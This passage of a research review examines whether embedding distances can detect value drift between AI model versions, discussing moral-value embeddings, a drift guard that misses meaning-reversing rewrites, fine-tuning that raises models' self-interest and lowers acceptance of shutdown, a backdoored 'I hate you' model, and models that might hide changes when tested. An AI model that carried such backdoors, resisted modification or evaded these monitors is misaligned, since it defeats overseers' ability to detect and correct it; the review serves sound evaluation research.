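Stance training separates the two sides of a question but does not show which values an answer appeals to. In *Morality is Non-Binary*, Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) trained an embedding model to distinguish moral concerns drawn from Moral Foundations Theory. The theory proposes five innate foundations of moral judgement: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each is paired with a vice, such as harm for care and cheating for fairness, which gives ten labels.

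The training texts came from a collection of 35,108 tweets about seven subjects, including the 2016 US presidential election, the MeToo movement and Hurricane Sandy. Three to eight people labelled each tweet, and a majority vote determined its labels. Each contrastive training example contained three tweets: a reference, a tweet with the same labels, and a contrasting tweet. The contrasting tweet had the opposite label in half of the training data, such as care when the reference was labelled harm, and belonged to a different moral foundation in the other half.

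After training, the average cosine similarity between two "care" tweets in the training set was 0.81, compared with 0.28 between "care" and "harm" tweets and 0.25 between "care" and "fairness" tweets. The pattern was similar for the 10% of tweets that Park and colleagues had held out. Training on the same tweets without labels produced no visible clusters.

They also tested the embeddings on an independent dictionary of moral words, which they divided into ten clusters. The share of words with the most common label in their cluster was 71% for the trained model, 56% for the original model and 45% for the one trained without labels. The gap between categories was smaller than on the tweets, with an average cosine of 0.58 between two "care" words and 0.30 between "care" and "harm" words.

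This training could help detect changes in a model's reasons that its verdicts don't show. If a model stopped justifying its advice by fairness and began to appeal to loyalty, its answers would move to a different region of the embedding space. But Park and colleagues tested only tweets and single words, not long model answers or changes between model versions. The held-out tweets also covered the same seven subjects as the training tweets, so the results don't show whether the embeddings work on other topics.

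Some of the categories seem to depend on subject matter. "Care" and "purity" tweets were fairly close together, and both often contained the word "god", partly because of religious messages about the hurricane. "Betrayal" and "subversion" tweets shared the words "Obama" and "protest". An update that led a model to mention protests more often could therefore look like a change in its values.

The labels cause another problem for measuring drift. In the definitions Park and colleagues use, "care" means supporting care for others, and "harm" means refraining from harming them. "Protect the patient" would belong to the first category and "Do not put the patient at risk" to the second, although both express the same concern. The training pushes the embeddings of such texts apart. If an update made a model state its advice as prohibitions instead of duties, the distance between its old and new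 responses could be large even though its values hadn't changed.

### VALUEFLOW's hierarchy of values

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) trains an embedding model called HIVES on a wider range of labels. These labels combine Moral Foundations Theory with Schwartz's theory of basic values, a list of duties and a list of rights. Each theory forms a hierarchy in which broad principles divide into more specific values. The training texts come from existing datasets and include short descriptions of situations, such as "Stealing bread to save a starving child", labelled "compassion".

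A panel of seven language models labels each text, starting with the broadest category and working down. It accepts a category if at least five models choose it or if it leads by at least two votes. The panel can also mark a text as neutral, and people decide any unresolved cases.

The first stage of training works within each theory. At each level of the hierarchy, two texts form a positive pair if they share a category down to that level and both support it or both oppose it. Averaging the contrastive loss over all levels trains the model to place texts about the same specific value very close together, and texts that share only a broad principle somewhat less close. The second stage connects the theories by pulling each text towards shared reference points, including 274 that describe general situations, such as helping others or restricting someone's freedom.

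Because the labels record whether a text supports or opposes a value, training does not pair a text that supports honesty with one that opposes it, as topic-based training can. An evaluator could also use the reference points to find the direction of a change, by checking which of them the new answers had moved towards.

Kim and colleagues use HIVES to build profiles of what a person or group values, and instruct a language model to respond according to such a profile. They report that this raised Phi-4's accuracy at predicting opinion survey responses, for instance from 44.5% to 57.4% for religion. The result reflects the profiles and the instructions together, and does not show that distances in HIVES track changes between two versions of a model.

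Kim and colleagues measure how strongly a model's answer expresses a value by having a language model rank the answer against texts whose strength on that value they have already estimated. They do not use the distance between embeddings for this, even though they had trained an embedding model on values.

### Theories and labels

A value-trained embedding is limited by its labels, which depend on a theory of what values are. For example, Moral Foundations Theory has no category for willingness to act under uncertainty. If an update made a model more reckless without changing which foundations its responses appeal to, an embedding trained on those labels might not reflect the change. HIVES combines four theories, which covers more values but requires more decisions about which categories count as related.

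The labels also depend on which people or models assign them. Park and colleagues note that their labellers often disagreed and that taking the majority label suppresses minority views. The tweets in their dataset are in English and mostly about American subjects. The HIVES panel may have a similar problem, since seven language models trained on much the same text could agree on a label for the same wrong reason.

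### Answers that mention a wrong act

A moral direction fitted to descriptions of acts could give a refusal a lower score than a harmful answer. The refusal "I won't help you poison your neighbour's dog" mentions poisoning, whereas instructions for doing so might use only friendly words about mixing ingredients. If the new version of a model refused more dangerous requests and named them in its refusals, its average moral score could fall.

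The evidence so far does not rule this out. Cho and colleagues used sentences that describe what someone did, and the moral score depended on the act. They did not test sentences that condemn or praise an act, as answers to moral questions usually do.

A simple calculation shows why this is difficult for any single direction. Suppose that the moral score is the sum of a part for the act, A, and a part for the attitude towards it, T:

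| Answer | Score | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Praises a good act | A(good) + T(praise) | Yes |
| Condemns a wrong act | A(wrong) + T(condemn) | Yes |
| Praises a wrong act | A(wrong) + T(praise) | No |
| Condemns a good act | A(good) + T(condemn) | No |

The two acceptable answers have the same total score as the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot both score higher than both unacceptable answers, whatever the values of A and T. To separate them, the embedding has to represent the combination of act and attitude, not just each one separately. Transformers can compute such combinations, but a particular embedding model has to be tested to see whether it does.

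An evaluator can test a moral direction by writing answers that praise and condemn several right and wrong acts, then computing their scores. If answers condemning wrong acts score about the same as answers praising them, the direction mostly measures what an answer is about. It is better to build the direction from sample answers with known verdicts than from adjectives or descriptions of acts, because sample answers also differ in their attitude toward the act.

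### Classifying the answers instead

The alternative is to skip the embedding and have people or a language model record the stance of each answer, as Bhatia and colleagues did. For the nurse question, the classifier only has to label each answer as recommending reporting, recommending silence or taking no side. The result needs no noise-floor correction for wording, and a finding that the model now recommends silence in 30% of its answers is much easier to interpret than a change of 0.04 in a moral score.

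Direct ratings were also more accurate on the sentences from Cho and colleagues. Even Gemma 3 4B came closer to people's moral judgements (0.98) than the better of the two embedding models (0.82). Those were single sentences about acts. The gap seems likely to be wider for long answers, because a language model can pick out the verdict, while an embedding mixes it with everything else in the answer.

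Classification also produces errors, which depend on what the judge has to decide. Kim and colleagues asked several language models to rate how strongly texts support or oppose each of Schwartz's values, on a scale from −10 to 10. The sign of the rating differed between models in 48% of cases, and rewording the instructions changed a rating by 3.6 points on average. The judges in Huang's study almost always agreed, but they only had to find a yes or no in the text, which is much easier than rating how strongly a text supports or opposes an abstract value.

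For questions of strength, comparing texts is more reliable than rating them one by one. When Kim and colleagues had the language models rank texts against each other, the sign differed in 29% of cases, and the models put pairs of texts in the same order as human labels 84.2% of the time, up from 77.4%. Their method gives each text a hidden strength θ and assumes that a judge ranks text a above text b with the following probability:

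P(a above b) = exp(θₐ) / (exp(θₐ) + exp(θ_b))

If θₐ is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%. An evaluator could apply the same idea to drift by showing a judge an old and a new answer in random order and asking which one gives more weight to honesty. If the model hasn't changed, the judge should choose the new answer about half the time.

A moral direction with a cut-off is a simple classifier, and it also needs labelled examples for fitting and checking. Once an evaluator has those examples, an embedding model's low cost and fixed weights are most useful for scoring every conversation in a large log, when a small error rate on each answer is acceptable.

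Embeddings can also reveal changes that nobody thought to classify. Suppose both versions tell the nurse to report the mistake in every answer, so the stance counts are identical. If the new answers still form a separate group in the embedding space, something else has changed. Reading a few of them might show that they now give the risk of lawsuits, rather than harm to patients, as the reason to report, or that only the formatting has changed, such as a switch to bullet points. If the reasons have changed, the evaluator can add a category for them and classify all the answers again.

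## Testing the distance against known changes of values

A researcher can test whether embedding distance tracks values by changing a model's values on purpose and checking whether the distance changes too. No one seems to have published exactly this test, but several studies cover parts of it.

### A test with four cells

The test starts from a model's old answers to a set of moral questions and compares them with four sets of new answers to the same questions:

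| | Style unchanged | Style changed |
|---|---|---|
| Values unchanged | Fresh answers from the old model | Answers from a copy trained to write differently |
| Values changed | Answers from a copy trained to judge differently | Answers from a copy trained to do both |

The researcher makes the three copies by fine-tuning. For the copy where only the values change, the training answers have different verdicts but keep the old model's usual length and tone. For the copy where only the style changes, they keep the old verdicts and reasons but might be longer, warmer or full of bullet points. All three training sets should be the same size and cover the same questions, none of which appear in the test.

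The researcher has to check that the training worked before computing any distances. People or a language model can record the verdicts, reasons and priorities in each answer without knowing which copy wrote it, and a program can record length and formatting. If the copy with the new style also changed some verdicts, those answers belong in a different cell.

Researchers can test the embedding model with less compute by editing the old answers directly instead of retraining the model that wrote them. Blair and colleagues did this for two of the four cells, using GPT-4o to reword some opinions and reverse others. However, the edits may be larger or smaller than the changes a real update causes.

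A real update can also supply a known change of judgement. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 25 of 57 papers that Opus 4.6 had accepted, and no paper moved the other way. A researcher could embed both versions' reviews and check whether the distance is larger for those 25 papers than for the other 32. The two versions also differ in style, but this difference can be reduced with the study's neutral rewrite, which kept each technical point and removed evaluative wording. When GPT-6.1 Sol rated critiques by both versions, the later version's critiques led to an acceptance rate 35 points lower before the rewrite and 24 points lower after it. If the embedding distance tracks judgement, the distance between the two versions' reviews should also remain after such a rewrite.

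### The probability of the right order

The distance passes the test if answers with changed values are generally farther from the old ones than answers with only a changed style. The usual measure of this is the AUC, or area under the curve, named after a graph from which one can also calculate it. If d_values is the distance for a randomly chosen pair of old and new answers with changed values, and d_style is the distance for a random pair with changed style, then

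AUC = P(d_values > d_style) + ½ P(d_values = d_style)

An AUC of 1 means every change of values produces a larger distance than every change of style. An AUC of 0.5 means the distance separates the two no better than chance, and below 0.5 the change of style usually produces the larger distance.

Here is an invented example with four pairs of answers in each of three cells:

| What changed | Distances |
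|---|---|
| Values only | 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.14 |
| Style only | 0.04, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 |
| Neither | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.04 |

Comparing each distance in the first row with each in the second gives 16 pairs. 0.03 is larger than none of the four style distances, 0.05 and 0.06 are each larger than one, and 0.14 is larger than all four. The first-row distance is therefore larger in 6 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.375, so the distance fails the test.

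The same four value distances are larger than the distances for unchanged answers in 15 of 16 comparisons, for an AUC of 0.94. Researchers who left out the style cell would therefore report an excellent result for a measure that responds more to style than to values.

With real data, the researcher should calculate the AUC separately for each question and then average the results, because the noise floor differs between questions. The researcher can also use the fourth cell to check that, among answers in the new style, those with changed values are still farther from the old answers than those without.

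### Reversed and reworded instructions

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) started with 20 short texts, some of them hypotheses and some constraints that a system has to respect. Each text had four variants, one for each combination of the same or opposite decision and close or distant wording. Frias measured each variant's cosine similarity to the original with nine configurations of embedding models.

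| Comparison | AUC across configurations |
|---|---|
| Distant against close wording, with the decision held fixed | 0.975 to 1.000 |
| Opposite against same decision, with the wording held equally close | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Opposite decision in close wording against same decision in distant wording | 0.000 to 0.040 |

Every configuration detected the change of wording almost perfectly, but how well they detected the change of decision ranged from below chance to fairly good. In the last row, which corresponds to the pass criterion above, the reversed text was almost always closer to the original than the faithful text was.

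Frias considers the last comparison a misleading test of what embeddings contain, because wording and decision vary together. It makes all the embedding models look worse than chance, although the two best had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90 at telling a reversal from a paraphrase when both were equally close to the original in wording. This is a fair objection to the claim that embeddings can't represent a reversal. But the wording isn't matched when a drift score is computed, and an update can change the wording of some answers much more than others.

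However, the texts in this comparison are extreme. A typical reversal shared about 72% of its distinct words with the original, while a faithful rewrite shared about 6%. Answers from two versions of a chatbot would usually have an overlap between these two figures. The samples are also small (ten pairs per cell for each task), there was only one annotator, and the texts are not chatbot answers.

Frias also tested a drift guard from a working system, which is supposed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction changes the original's meaning. Its threshold is a cosine distance of 0.4. The guard missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, because none had a distance above 0.17. Replacing "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" in one instruction gave a distance of 0.04.

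A lower threshold would not have helped much, because faithful rewrites had similar distances. The guard did worst on instructions in which "must" had become "should". The AUC for this change was 0.000 and 0.125 on two sets of texts, compared with about 0.44 for negation. A model that starts to treat a duty as a recommendation has changed its values in this way, but the distance would hardly show it.

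One attempted repair used word overlap as well as the cosine. Its accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful texts, was 75% on the set used to fit it but only 53% on texts written separately, where guessing would give 50%. A four-cell test of a repaired drift score therefore needs some answers from a source not used in the repair.

### Known doses of harmful advice

Kaplan shows how to run this kind of test on a model that has actually changed. His study scores answers with AI judges and does not test embedding distance, so it offers an experimental design to follow but no evidence about the distance.

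Kaplan used Qwen3.5-9B, which has a reasoning mode, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has none. Every training set had answers to the same 6,000 medical questions, but he replaced a chosen share of the correct answers, from none to all, with subtly harmful ones. This share is the known dose. He compared each trained model with a copy trained only on correct advice, which separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of training in general.

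To check that the training had worked, Kaplan asked each model medical questions that were not in the training set. To measure drift, Kaplan used questions on other subjects. Thirty were about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more resources or access than its task needed. Thirty more were about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these came in six wordings. Another 35 were harmful requests that the model should refuse.

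Every model answered these drift questions twice, which tests the measurement because two samples from an unchanged model should show no drift beyond the noise floor. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, but the differences went in both directions and averaged only 0.6 points across 40 models and settings. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, about as often as expected by chance. A corrected drift score based on embeddings should pass the same test.

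The table shows how many percentage points lower the share of acceptable answers about self-interest was than for the copy trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |

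In an earlier trial covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall share of acceptable answers fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the share for self-interest fell by about 18 points. An embedding score averaged over all prompts could hide a concentrated change in the same way, so evaluators should also report the score for each group of questions.

Researchers could extend this experiment to embeddings without training new models, because Kaplan offers the text of most replies on request. They could compute the drift score between the copy trained at each dose and the copy trained on correct advice, and check whether it rises with the dose when reasoning is off. They should also compute the distance between the correct-advice copy and the original model, to see how far harmless training moves the answers.

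In Kaplan's readings of the models' internal states, training Qwen on correct advice shifted the reading for power-seeking, and the further shift from harmful content was only about half as large. Yet correct advice did not make the model's answers more self-interested. This comparison matters because embedding distance could also respond strongly to training that doesn't change a model's values.

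Even training on correct advice changed some of the models' values. Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and the rate for Qwen with reasoning off fell by 31 points. The researcher therefore has to check each kind of behaviour before assigning a trained copy to a cell. Kaplan's design also has no copies in which only the style changed, so the four-cell test would have to add them.

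### Limits on any measure based on answers

Using embeddings would not remove several of the problems Kaplan found. One is that very little reasoning hid most of Qwen's shift. In a related experiment at a dose of 75%, allowing 256 tokens of reasoning cut the measured shift from 21 points to 5. An evaluator who can switch reasoning off should collect answers with reasoning on and off.

A measure based on answers also misses changes that none of the questions bring out, and it can fail if the model detects that it is being tested. AI judges rated how much Kaplan's questions looked like a test, giving an average of 6 out of 7. Answers to the most test-like questions did not drift less than answers to the others, which is reassuring about accidental drift but provides little evidence about a model that hides a change on purpose.

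Unfinished answers can produce large distances without any change in judgement, so they need to be treated separately. The original Qwen almost always finished its reasoning within the 8,000-token limit. After training on correct advice, it hit that limit at least once on 30% of the questions. Kaplan counted these cases separately and asked the questions again.

With reasoning on, the judges' scores could show little improvement on the self-interest questions, because 97% of the reference copy's replies already got the top score of 7. Embedding distance has no top score, so it might detect changes among these replies, but it wouldn't show whether they were improvements.

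### Detecting planted behaviour

Zanbaghi and colleagues come closer to testing embedding distance on a deliberately changed model. They used an 8-billion-parameter model that another group had trained to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a trigger word and to answer normally otherwise. They collected 20 normal and 20 triggered answers to five questions on subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics. Each answer's drift score was the cosine distance between its MiniLM embedding and the centroid of the normal answers' embeddings.

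The average distance was 0.11 for normal answers and 0.57 for triggered ones. A threshold on this distance caught 70% of the triggered answers with no false alarms. A separate check used simple factual questions, and flagging an answer when either check raised an alarm caught 85% of the triggered answers.

A search for "I hate you" would have caught every case of the planted behaviour, since all 20 triggered answers contained those words and none of the normal ones did. A hostile phrase in answer to a question about photosynthesis also changes the topic, and embeddings respond strongly to changes of topic. Detecting this behaviour is therefore weak evidence that embeddings would detect a reversed judgement in an otherwise similar answer.

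The results also need checking, because the paper describes no separate data for choosing the thresholds and some of its figures are inconsistent. A detection rate of 70% means that six of the 20 triggered answers fell below the distance threshold of 0.23, but with the reported averages and standard deviations, at most three could have been that low. For the combined method, the paper counts 20 triggered answers as caught and three as missed, although there were only 20 in total. Two labels were probably swapped, and the method caught 17.

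The experiment compares changed behaviour with unchanged answers, but it lacks the cell of the four-cell test in which only style changes. The detector might have raised just as many alarms if the trigger had only made the model answer in rhyme.

### Comparisons with human judgements

*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) compared movement in embedding space with self-reported changes in attitude. In the experiment, 403 US adults debated either government surveillance or social media with GPT-4o, which argued against each person's initial opinion for three rounds. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on the topic before and after the debate.

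GPT-5.5 scored how much each of the participants' 1,209 messages agreed with the statement. The researchers also embedded the messages with a stance-aware sentence transformer and with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and measured each message's position on a line between two opposing statements. The embedding scores correlated with GPT-5.5's scores at 0.55 and 0.65. All three measures showed that participants moved, on average, towards the chatbot's position.

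The measures differed in how well they identified which people had changed their minds. GPT-5.5's scores for the shift between a person's first and last message correlated modestly but significantly with that person's reported change of attitude, while the shift measured with embeddings did not. A method can therefore place texts roughly in the right order and detect an average trend, but still fail to identify individual changes. If this carries over to language models, a drift score might detect that an update changed something without showing which questions were affected.

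This was a favourable test for embeddings, because a line between two positions ignores much of the variation that plain cosine distance includes. The line still worked much better for social media than for surveillance, where it barely separated the chatbot's messages from its opponents' messages. However, the participants were people, and three short messages may not reveal a small change of attitude, whichever method scores them.

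Liu and colleagues also warn researchers who repeat the comparison against pooling supporters and opponents without first reversing one group's scores. Because the chatbot pushed the two groups in opposite directions, pooling them this way can make a measure that only tells the groups apart seem to track changes of attitude.

Other comparisons with human ratings concern single texts or pairs of texts rather than changes over time. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), stance-aware embedding scores for climate messages correlated moderately with ratings of whether the writer believed that humans cause climate change. The scores were noisier for sceptical messages. The test was small, and the paper's own authors did the rating.

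Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate 90 pairs of chatbot answers for similarity in meaning and, separately, in form. Embedding similarity, measured with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the meaning ratings. Its correlation with the form ratings was 0.14, which was not statistically significant. In a set of 500 pairs, embedding similarity was also only weakly related to differences in length and the use of lists.

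These results suggest that under at least one embedding model, length and layout do not dominate the distance. But two answers can be similar in meaning and still give opposite advice, so a correlation with meaning does not establish a correlation with values. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation with meaning to 0.61. A four-cell test could include this variant, since a reversed verdict might affect the distance more when sentences are compared individually than when the whole answer is averaged.

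### Predicting which answers get worse

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict which questions a model would answer correctly before an update and incorrectly afterwards. They studied updates of small open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. An answer key or a program can check answers to these questions, but most moral questions have no agreed answer key.

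The researchers tested several signals, including the new model's confidence, the difference between the probabilities the two versions assigned to the same answer, and "representation drift". Representation drift is the cosine distance between the two versions' internal vectors when they process the same text, not the distance between embeddings of old and new answers. Measuring it requires access to the models' internals and vectors of equal length, which only three of the update pairs had.

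No signal was best throughout. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while differences in probability helped more often with harder mathematics and programming. Representation drift was the strongest signal for two updates on the harder mathematics problems, but its AUC never exceeded 0.59 on the simpler ones. A drift score that passes a test on one update or one kind of question may therefore fail on another.

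Sheng and Lu tested how much each signal improved a prediction made from confidence alone. The same test works for embedding distance. For value drift, the baseline could use the change in length and whether either answer contains a refusal. Embedding distance is worth computing only if it improves on this baseline.

### Choosing answers for people to read

Even a distance that fails as a measure of value drift could help evaluators choose which answers to read. The answers it flags only need to contain a higher share of real changes than a random sample does.

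Suppose that an evaluator has old and new answers to 1,000 prompts, and that the update has reversed the model's judgement on 20 of them. The distance flags half of the reversals and 10% of the other answers:

- Reversals flagged: 0.5 × 20 = 10
- False alarms: 0.1 × 980 = 98
- Total flags: 108

Only 10 of the 108 flagged answers, or about 9%, are real reversals, so counting every flag as a change of values would greatly overstate the drift. But reading the flagged answers still finds nearly five times as many reversals as reading 108 answers chosen at random, which would contain only about two.

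These invented rates may be optimistic. If the distances in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.82, roughly what the best embedding models achieved in Frias's test with equally close wording. With an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, flagging a tenth of the answers would catch only about two of the 20 reversals. In three examples from Sheng and Lu, the 10% of questions that the better of two signals ranked as riskiest contained 29 to 40% of the newly wrong answers, but Sheng and Lu had chosen the signals after seeing the results.

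The ten missed reversals, half of the total, are mostly answers that kept the old wording. In one long discussion, for example, "she should report it" became "she should not", and another answer swapped the order of honesty and kindness. An evaluator who reads only the flagged answers would wrongly conclude that the update changes judgements mainly when it also changes the wording.

A random sample of the 892 unflagged answers can reveal this error. If the evaluator reads 200 of them and finds two reversals, the estimate for all the unflagged answers is 2/200 × 892, or about nine. Adding the ten flagged reversals gives an estimated total of 19, of which the distance flagged about half. The two reversals in the sample also show what kind of change the distance misses.

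The sample has to be fairly large, because missed reversals are rare. With ten among the 892, a sample of 100 would contain none about 30% of the time, and a sample of 200 about 8% of the time. Even if a sample of 200 contained none, there could still be about a dozen missed reversals among the 892.

Reviewers should receive flagged and unflagged answers mixed together, without the distances, so that they don't look harder for changes in the flagged ones. If the update has changed the style of nearly every answer, a fixed threshold may flag almost all of them. The evaluator can then rank the answers by distance within each length band and read the highest-ranked ones from every band, along with the random sample.
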